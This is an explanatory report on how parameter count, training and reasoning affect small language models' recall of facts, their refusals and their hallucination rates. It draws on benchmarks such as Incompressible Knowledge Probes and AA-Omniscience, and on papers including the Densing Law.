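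Gu and colleagues' theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. In their experiments the exponent was 1.15, so doubling the size cut this threshold by a little more than half, and a fact ten times rarer needed a model about seven times larger. Smith and colleagues' formula implies that a topic ten times rarer needs a model only twice as large. Much of the difference probably arises because their formula uses the number of works on a topic instead of the number of exposures to a fact. Gu and colleagues also tested the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA. Larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects, but the popularity required fell at a different rate in each family.

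Small models may also forget rare material before they see it again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted examples of new tasks into the training text of models from 4M to 4B parameters. One task was to learn an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs. The models learned less when the same number of examples came in larger batches with longer gaps between them. Larger models retained more from one batch to the next. In a 20M model, learning from unrelated text often disturbed the neurons the task relied on, but in a 1B model it hardly did.

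Those results were for tasks, but an experiment at Apple suggests the same is true of facts. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.4B model on the atomic numbers of the elements. For the fifth of elements mentioned least often in its training data, the model got 17% right. Adding about 10% more parameters, drawn from a large bank for each question, raised this to 83%. Each part of the bank is trained only on text about similar subjects, so training on unrelated text does not change it. The bank as a whole also adds a lot of capacity, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from that protection.

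Overlap between concepts, competition for capacity and forgetting during training would each explain why larger models recall rarer facts, so the good fit of Smith and colleagues' formula does not show which is the cause. The cause matters to users of small models because a better prompt might retrieve a fact that overlap obscures, but not one that the model never stored or has since overwritten.

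## What a tenfold larger model gains, and whether newer small models know more

An 8B model needs eight times as much memory as a 1B model at the same precision, so it helps to know how many more questions the larger model is likely to answer correctly. The best-known formulas for the effect of size describe how well a model predicts text in general, so they do not give that number.

### Loss and factual accuracy

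While training a model, developers track its *loss*, which measures how poorly it predicts each next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one at 1/1,000 costs about ten. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their average loss:

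L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training text. In the original fit, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the second term by a little over half, and ten times as much text cuts the third by a little under half. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), such laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if they are carefully tuned, although extrapolating from models that small requires care.

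Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for an 8B model. Developers of small models now use far more. Nvidia trained Nemotron-3-8B on 3.8 trillion tokens in 2023, or 475 per parameter according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. Developers do this because the optimum counts only training compute, whereas a smaller model also takes less compute each time someone uses it. But extra text shrinks only the third term, so an 8B model's loss cannot fall below E + A/N^α however long it trains.

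Average loss is a poor measure of factual accuracy because so few tokens depend on any one fact. Picking the right founding year out of 500 candidates takes about 9 bits. If a museum's founding year appears 100 times in a billion tokens, learning it perfectly saves at most 900 bits, which lowers the average loss by less than a millionth of a bit per token. Learning a thousand such dates would lower it by about 0.001 bits per token, and predicting punctuation slightly better could lower it by the same amount.

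Researchers have also tried to predict benchmark scores from loss, with mixed results. Two models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that this relationship is unreliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that only a minority of formulas for predicting benchmark scores extrapolate reliably. Training data may be one reason, since *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that it is the main influence on how a model's training loss translates into its loss on other text.

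*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises predictably with training compute. However, its models shared a training recipe, while the small models people download come from many companies with different data and methods. Skills may also differ in how much they benefit from size, so *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) looks for the best balance of parameters and training text separately for knowledge questions and for code, using the loss on each instead of the overall average.

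### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, measures factual recall directly with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that almost no model can recall. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones, and 557 come from Wikidata. Another 345 ask about computer scientists, and Li added the remaining 97 from other sources, some written by hand.

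Six "landmark" models determined the tiers. The smallest was Qwen2.5 0.5B, followed by models of 7.6B, 32B, 235B and 1,000B, and finally Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong. The method produces some odd placements, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings in the third tier, apparently because Qwen2.5 7B, the second landmark, got it wrong.

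A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line was:

accuracy = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ P

Accuracy is in per cent and P is the number of parameters in billions. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the models (R² = 0.91). It gives 24% for a 1B model, 34% for a 4B model and 39% for an 8B model. Moving from 1B to 8B adds about 14 points. Each doubling, such as from 4B to 8B, adds about 5 points but takes twice as many extra parameters as the previous one.

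Those averages combine tiers with very different gains. The table shows how many points each tier gains from a tenfold increase in size, with the scores of three Llama models as examples.

| Tier | Example | Gain per tenfold increase | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7.2 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 | 60% | 96% | 99% |
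| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 | 13% | 51% | 81% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 | 0% | 3% | 22% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 7 | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | 2.2 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| All | | 15.9 | 24% | 39% | 52% |

The tiers are more informative than the average for someone choosing a small model. Nearly all the difference between the 1B and 8B Llama models is in the second, third and fourth tiers, where the larger model gains 36, 38 and 21 points. Errors and refusals would fall from 40% to 4% for a user who mostly asks about well-known composers and prime ministers, but both models would be nearly useless for questions about the founding of small towns.

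The overall gain also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each one subtracts a point, as in the Omniscience Index, a tenfold increase in size raises the score by 29.5 points instead of 15.9, because larger models also give fewer wrong answers on this test. The fit is looser, though (R² = 0.83).

### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

A model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size, but its accuracy grows much more slowly. Li attributes this to a power law in how often facts appear on the web, where a few are very common and most are rare.

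Suppose the second most common fact appears half as often as the first, the third appears a third as often, and so on. If the mentions of the most common fact count as one unit, the top 1,000 facts have 7.5 units in total, the top 10,000 have 9.8 and the top 100,000 have 12.1. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts adds 2.3 units. If people ask about facts in proportion to how often the web mentions them, a model that stores the most common facts first will gain about the same number of points from each tenfold increase in capacity.

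The design of the test also helps produce a straight line. Each landmark of known size is between four and fifteen times larger than the one before, and each tier has the same number of questions, so a similar number of questions becomes answerable at each step up in size. That would make accuracy rise roughly with the logarithm of size however facts are distributed in the world. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar trend on trivia questions that nobody had sorted by model size, so the trend probably isn't only a result of the test's design. But the figure of 15.9 is the average of the seven gains in the table, and a different mix of questions would change it.

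### Departures from the trend

The line predicts individual models only roughly. When Li estimated each open model's size from its accuracy, using a line fitted to the other models, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 14% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, equivalent to about 8 points of accuracy. Doubling a model's size adds less than that, so a good 4B model can easily beat a poor 8B one. Ministral 3B, for example, scored 36.5%, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 34.0%. Among models of 7B to 9B, scores ranged from 34.0% to 45.9% (Ministral 8B), a gap nearly as large as the average gain from 1B to 8B.

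Some of this scatter reflects how readily a model guesses. On the fifth tier, Ministral 8B answered almost every question and got 88% wrong, while Nemotron Nano declined about 97% and so missed points it might have gained by guessing. Guessing also affects comparisons within a model family. Llama 3 8B scored 43.8%, which is typical of a 17B model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2%. But Llama 3.1 declined about 94% of fifth-tier questions and Llama 3 only about half, so Llama 3.1's lower score does not prove that it had stored fewer facts.

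Guessing can also make a tiny model look knowledgeable. SmolLM2-360M scored 18% on the hardest tier, slightly above GPT-5's 17%, and gave wrong answers to nearly all the rest. Half of the questions in that tier ask for a computer scientist's research field and an example of their work. A correct field alone earns half a point, and there are only 14 fields. Given its overall score, the line would put SmolLM2-360M at about 2B parameters, five times its real size.

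Benjamin and Lawrence, who replicated the first version of the study, found more basic problems. According to the paper, a model could score below zero on a tier, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of those on computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Correcting for both problems reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li then removed 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and estimated 4.7 trillion. The revised paper still has inconsistencies. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is estimated at about 490B parameters in the text but 86B in the results table.

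The trend was much more robust than the size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence found a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase in model size for every reasonable subset of models, including those under 30B. Small changes in the fitted line can move the estimate for a model of undisclosed size by trillions of parameters, but they matter much less for the difference between a 1B and an 8B model.

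A more serious limitation for ordinary users is the narrow range of facts. Every question in the three hardest tiers comes from Wikidata or concerns a computer scientist, and many ask for a founding year. Even on founding years, models did 20 points better on journals and 31 points worse on towns and other places than expected from the number of Wikipedia editions covering each subject. Li suggests this is because every citation of an article repeats the journal's name and a date, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Medical or legal facts could have quite different slopes.

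### Total and active parameters

For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicts factual recall better than active size does. Among the 41 such models in the fit, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active size for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the active sizes fall between 10B and 40B, too narrow a range to explain much of the variation. In the first version of the study, estimates based on active size were typically only 13% worse. Even so, they agree that a model with 600B total parameters recalls facts about as well as a 600B dense model, and much better than a dense model the size of its active part.

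Google's models show the same pattern at a smaller scale. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4B of its 26B parameters for each token, scored 45.2%, close to the 47.0% of the dense Gemma 4 31B and far above the 33.0% of Gemma 3 4B. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B is one exception. It has 80B parameters in total but scored only 33.1%, about what the line gives for a dense 4B model.

On this evidence, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B should recall facts more like a 15B model than a 3B one. Li did not test it, but the line gives 43% for its total size and 31% for its active size. Its low active size mainly makes it faster.

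### The Densing Law

All of these comparisons treat size as the main influence on what a model knows. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) argues that small models are improving so quickly that size alone soon becomes a poor guide to ability. It defines a model's *capability density* as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. A 2B model that matches an 8B reference model has a density of 4.

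To estimate effective size, the researchers trained six small models with between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a version of the loss formula to their results. Most models that small score no better than chance on benchmarks, so the researchers used larger released models to work out how loss translates into scores. They could then use any model's score to calculate how large a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would have to be to match it.

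Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density among released models doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B, which was four months older and nearly three times larger.

The method has weaknesses. The reference models stop at 0.8B, so the effective size of any larger model is extrapolated. The trend also follows the best model at each date, so a typical new release may be well below it. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether density rises simply because developers spend more and more computation on small models. The reference models are all trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on ten trillion can have a high density without any advance in method.

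### Do newer models know more for their size?

Li tested whether the Densing Law applies to factual recall, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li added release date to the formula that predicts accuracy from model size. Among these models, doubling the size raises accuracy by about 4.5 points. Li used the more recent estimate that density doubles every 3.5 months. At that rate, models of a fixed size should gain 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.29 a month.

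The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That rules out anything close to the Densing Law for these questions, but not slower progress. A gain of 0.33 points a month would be equivalent to a doubling in size about every 14 months. Leaving out the six models below 1B raised the estimate to 0.20 points a month, which is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Benjamin and Lawrence also tested the result in other ways, such as allowing for differences between companies and leaving out reasoning models, and the trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

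If size means active parameters, however, accuracy rose by 0.84 points a month, mainly because more of the recent models are mixture-of-experts models. Someone who has plenty of memory and cares mostly about speed can therefore get a more knowledgeable model than a few years ago, but the gain is much smaller for someone whose phone has room for only 4B parameters.

Li also ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for four other benchmarks.

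| Benchmark | Content | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 points |

Scores have risen faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. This supports a distinction between skills and facts, though some of the rise could come from developers training on similar questions. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence because it covers only ten models, and developers seldom publish SimpleQA scores for their smallest models.

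The results show that a small model that matches an older, larger one on reasoning may still know far fewer facts. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the results do not refute the Densing Law in general, because only one of the law's five benchmarks was mainly about knowledge. Xiao and colleagues had themselves warned that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks.

### Why skills might compress and facts might not

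Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed in a way that arbitrary facts can't. One short procedure for addition works for any pair of numbers, and with better training a model may learn a shorter or more reliable one. No procedure gives the year a particular museum opened, so a model has to store about 9 bits for each such date, however good its training.

This limit on storage explains why knowledge cannot double every few months indefinitely, but not why it has hardly improved at all. If newer models need fewer parameters for skills, they should have more left for facts. Ordinary models are also some way from the limit. Ye, Feldman and Talwar showed that a 110M model could memorise as many Wikipedia facts as a 1.3B model when they chose its training text carefully. The flat trend may therefore reflect developers' focus on reasoning and coding since 2023 more than any limit on storage.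 If newer models decline to answer more often, that could also hide some progress by lowering their scores.

The scores of individual small models fit a picture of slow and uneven improvement.

| Model | Year | All tiers | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 2025 | 42% | 55% |
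| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 2025 | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 2026 | 44% | 68% |

Qwen3.5 9B was 6.5 points ahead of Mistral 7B, which is at least 27 months older. Qwen's larger size accounts for nearly 2 of those points. At the rate the Densing Law implies, the age difference alone should have put it about 35 points ahead. It did much better on the third tier, where a 9B model has most to gain, but reasoning before answering probably helped. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, Li found that reasoning added 2.3 points on average, with the largest benefit in the third and fourth tiers.

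Google's mid-sized models have also levelled off. Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8%, Gemma 3 27B 46.5% and Gemma 4 31B 47.0%. The last increase is no larger than the line predicts for four billion extra parameters.

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B may be a counterexample. One of its makers is ModelBest, which developed the Densing Law with Tsinghua. Artificial Analysis gave it −2 on the Omniscience Index in December 2026, ahead of two larger models, Qwen3.8 27B at −6 and K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B at −11. But a score of −2 could mean 10% right and 12% wrong, or 40% right and 42% wrong. Only the accuracy figures could show whether the new model knows more than the larger ones or is just better at declining to answer when unsure.

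## Facts that are stored but not reliably recalled

A wrong answer does not show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but failed to recall it. A better prompt can retrieve the fact only in the second case.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out how common each failure is. A language model extracted the facts and wrote ten questions about each, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

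### Testing one fact in ten ways

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the ten questions about this fact test whether a model has encoded it. In one, the model sees the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the word "bassist", and has to continue the text. In the other, it sees the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name.

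Four questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the others. The other four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. It passed a question if it gave more right answers than wrong ones, ignoring partial answers and refusals. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either question asked with the passage, but as known only if it passes all four asked without it. If a model always names Paterson but gets the band right in only four of eight attempts at one reverse question, the fact therefore counts as encoded but not known.

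The researchers repeated the test of knowledge with *thinking*, in which a model generates intermediate text before its answer. Some models have special training for this, while others do it only if the prompt asks them to. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Names Paterson when given the passage | Passes all four questions directly | Passes all four after thinking |
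|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The last profile is rare. It covers facts that a model infers or guesses from other facts, and encoded facts that the test missed.

### Encoding and recall by size

The four Gemma 3 models are the only ones in the study that show the effect of size within an open-weight family. The last column is calculated from the published results.

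| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
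| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |

Encoding failures fall steeply with size, as expected from the storage limits described earlier. Recall failures rise from 13% of facts at 1B to about 30% at 4B and then stay near that level. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger Gemma stores more facts but does not necessarily get better at retrieving them.

The last column suggests that size helps with both storage and recall. The 27B model has encoded about five times as many facts as the 1B model, yet its chance of directly recalling any one of them is 47%, compared with 6% for the 1B model. The extra facts are probably more obscure too, which makes the improvement more impressive.

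GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the test, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% to 34% of the full set. Most of their errors are therefore failures to recall facts they have encoded. This is also true for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro has encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalls 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. Smaller models have a much larger gap in encoding, so when a 4B model gets an obscure fact wrong, it is more likely to lack the fact altogether.

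Some of the recall failures may be storage failures. Both encoding questions ask for the bassist, so they don't test whether the model has stored the link from Paterson to the band. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Calderon and colleagues attribute the gap to recall, because models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones in multiple choice. But a model given "Love and Money" as an option can check whether Paterson was that band's bassist, which uses the fact in its original direction. Lu and colleagues found that each direction takes up separate storage capacity, so a model may have stored only one. The problem matters less for small models, which mostly failed in both directions.

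### Thinking before answering

In models specially trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3, calculated from the table, are 4% at 1B, 11% at 4B, 18% at 12B and 21% at 27B.

Gemma 3 had no such training, and the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. This made the three larger models more likely to produce a right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right almost every time. A user who asks only once may therefore gain little from the prompt.

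Gemma's weak results could be due to its size or to its lack of training in thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested models that had learned to think, with and without their thinking. On TriviaQA, thinking raised the score of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41% to 55%, nearly the same gain as for the 20B model GPT-OSS (45% to 60%). A 1.5B model improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%. Training thus seems to make thinking useful at 7B, but perhaps not at 1.5B. However, the 1.5B model was built from one specialised in mathematics, so size may not be the only reason for its smaller gain. Forcing a model to skip the thinking it was trained to do may also lower its score, which would exaggerate the benefit of thinking.

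Thinking helps even when the task, such as naming a bassist, requires no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two explanations in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that thinking gives the model more computation before it answers. When they replaced its thoughts with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on hard factual questions was 26%, compared with 21% without thinking. The other is that recalling related facts can lead the model to the answer. It named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but the right one after listing the kings in order.

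False intermediate facts make a wrong final answer more likely. When all the intermediate facts were true, 41% of final answers were right, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions account for part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question. The smallest model that Gekhman and colleagues tested has 32B parameters. A 3B model would probably recall fewer related facts correctly, and so gain less from generating them before it answers.

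### Different answers to the same question

A single answer reveals little about how close a model came to giving a different one. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models of 7B to 32B parameters the same questions 150 times each, at temperature 1. The 100 questions were about annual events, such as who won the Monaco Grand Prix, and each was asked for both 2020 and 2022.

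Ricco and colleagues analysed a question for a given model only if the model gave at least five right answers and at least five wrong ones. On these questions, the share of wrong answers averaged 81%, ranging from 66% for Phi-4, a 14B model, to 88% for Mistral 7B. They conclude that hallucinations come mainly from unstable retrieval, not missing knowledge.

The selection of questions makes that conclusion hard to support. Removing questions that a model almost never got right also removes the clearest cases of missing knowledge. Five right answers out of 150 don't prove that a model knows a fact. A model that picked at random from the 20 drivers in a Formula 1 season would name the champion seven or eight times in 150 attempts, on average. Sixty right answers out of 150, when there are many plausible alternatives, are much better evidence of unstable recall.

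The figures also don't estimate how often these models are wrong in general, because the selection removed 22% of the questions, including any that a model nearly always got right. It also left each model with a different set of questions. A larger model might occasionally answer a hard question that a smaller one never gets right, which would add that question to the larger model's set and raise its error rate. This may be one reason Gemma 2 27B, at 86%, did no better than Gemma 2 9B.

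The grading was also strict. The prompt called for extensive, detailed answers, and the grading model counted false details and failures to address the question as hallucinations, so an answer could name the right winner and still count as wrong. Some questions had a false premise, since Wimbledon was cancelled in 2020.

Correct answers to a question tended to resemble one another more than wrong ones did. A classifier trained on two-thirds of the answers to a question used this difference to label the rest with 87% accuracy, but labelling every answer as wrong would have scored about 81%. The method also needs labelled answers to the same question, so it can't help with a new one.

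A simpler approach is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works if, for example, the right answer has a probability of 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%, but it fails if one wrong answer has 50%. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on three models with 7B or 8B parameters. Taking the most common of 32 answers improved accuracy only slightly, evidently because the most common answer was often wrong.

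Many of these errors begin with the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected 40% to 50% of errors in 13 of the models, including the 70B and 72B models. It corrected a smaller share in the other three, which all had 1B parameters or fewer.

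The first token of an answer is also a hint. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place might guess Paris if told that the city starts with P. To separate the hint from stored knowledge, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. Four models of 7B to 70B parameters continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about answers they had failed to produce, but guessing could still explain many of the corrections.

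### How many errors prompting or training could fix

The Gemma 3 results give a rough upper limit on what better prompting or training could achieve. Among the facts each model failed to recall directly, the share it had encoded was 14% at 1B, 36% at 4B, 53% at 12B and 63% at 27B. An 8B model would probably fall between 36% and 53%. A fact counted as a failure if the model missed at least one of four questions about it, so these percentages only approximate shares of wrong answers.

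Sok and colleagues obtained a somewhat higher figure by having Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 16 times, with reasoning. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 59% of the questions the model had originally answered incorrectly. That figure includes lucky guesses, and a user would still have to know which answer to believe.

Yang and colleagues showed how much training can improve a model's recall of stored facts. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. The table shows accuracy before and after training. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches.

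| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30% → 46% | 23% → 37% | 21% → 34% | 16–23% |
| TriviaQA | 64% → 70% | 55% → 66% | 49% → 60% | 17–24% |
| PopQA | 24% → 31% | 21% → 27% | 17% → 22% | 6–10% |
| SimpleQA | 5% → 5% | 4% → 4% | 4% → 4% | About 0% |

Training helped most on questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly before. On Natural Questions, it corrected about half of the errors for which 9 to 16 of 128 earlier attempts had been right, but only 6% to 13% of those for which none had. The latter corrections suggest that even 128 failures don't prove that a fact is missing. However, the training rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones no more than refusals, so some of the gains may come from guessing more often or more skilfully.

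Prompting alone has achieved less. The step-by-step prompt recovered only 4% of the facts that Gemma 3 4B could not recall directly. Rewording the questions made no significant difference to any of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested. Prompts can do more when the problem is the form of the answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77% of cases, the only problem with the new answer was that it had the wrong format or too many words, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the lost answers.

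In 7B and 8B models, training has fixed about a fifth of errors on fairly common facts, and prompting and training together may fix around half at most. Fixing most of the rest would require a larger model, better training text or a document that contains the answer. About six in seven of the facts that Gemma 3 1B could not recall directly were not stored in the model. For obscure facts like those in SimpleQA, even a 7B or 8B model would gain little from better recall of stored facts.

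## Why greater size does not reliably lower the hallucination rate

When a model has not stored a fact, no prompt can retrieve it, and the best the model can do is decline to answer. Declining is a separate ability from storing facts, so a model that has stored many facts may still be more likely to guess when it lacks an answer than a model that has stored very few.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and greater size could in principle raise or lower it. A larger model may be better at recognising that a name is unfamiliar, but it also has more material for a convincing guess.

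### Accuracy and guessing in open-weight models

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose prompt encourages models to decline when unsure. Among open-weight models, accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Parameter count alone was not enough to predict a model's Omniscience Index. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for instance, had a higher index than some models of its own size and some larger ones.

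By about March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had published scores for many more small models. The table shows scores for three model families and Nemotron. The Qwen3.5 and Nemotron models reasoned before answering. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index | Wrong when it answers |
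|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.9% | 32% | −31 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 84% | −77 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 99% | −83 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.5% | 90% | −66 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.9% | 67% | −55 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42% | −30 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.4% | 75% | −41 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | −57 | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 82% | −56 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21.0% | 80% | −42 | 75% |
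| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 31.4% | 89% | −30 | 66% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 11.3% | 61% | −43 | 83% |

Accuracy rises with size in every family, but the hallucination rate changes differently in each. Gemma's reaches 99% at 4B, meaning the model almost never declines to answer, and is still 90% at 27B. Llama's falls from 67% at 1B to 42% at 8B, then rises to 75% at 70B. It seems to fall again after that, since Jackson and colleagues earlier placed the 405B version among the models with low rates. Qwen's stays near 80% from 4B to 27B and is 89% at 397B. Rates for all the models under 10B in these results range from 32% to 99%, and the range for open-weight models above 100B is almost the same, 34% to 95%.

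These differences can cancel out a large gain in knowledge. Qwen3.5 397B-A17B is fifty times larger than Llama 3.1 8B and gets nearly four times as many questions right. But it also gets 61% of all questions wrong, compared with 38% for Llama, so the two models have about the same index.

Only the last column improves steadily with size. In each family, a larger model's answers are less likely to be wrong. That matters to a user deciding whether to believe an answer, but even the largest model in the table is wrong two-thirds of the time when it answers these expert-level questions.

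### Declining more often and declining well

Llama 3.1 8B, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Qwen3.5 9B are close in size, yet their hallucination rates are 42%, 61% and 82%. When they answer, all three are wrong 83% of the time. Nemotron's lead over Qwen on the index therefore comes entirely from answering fewer questions. Declining at random could have had the same effect, but Nemotron may have stored fewer of the facts than Qwen, in which case it must have declined selectively to get the same share of its answers right.

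Two of the lowest hallucination rates in the March results belong to models too small to hold much factual knowledge. The rate is 32% for Gemma 3 270M and 37% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, but only because they leave most questions unanswered. When they do answer, each is wrong about 97% of the time. Some of the unanswered questions may reflect a failure to produce any output rather than caution, since the grading counts an empty reply as not attempted. Qwen3.5 0.8B got only 1.1% of the questions right, while the older and smaller Qwen3 0.6B got 5.5%.

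Later in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that Jackson and colleagues had tested, at 1%. G9v3-3B, a 3B model, came second with 12%. A 1% rate means that MiniCPM5-1B answered at most about 1% of the questions wrongly, so its index must be around −1 or higher, better than every model in the table. A 1B model can evidently learn to decline, but it is too small to know many answers to questions written for experts, so it must decline nearly all of them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit systems with a search tool, where declining can trigger a search.

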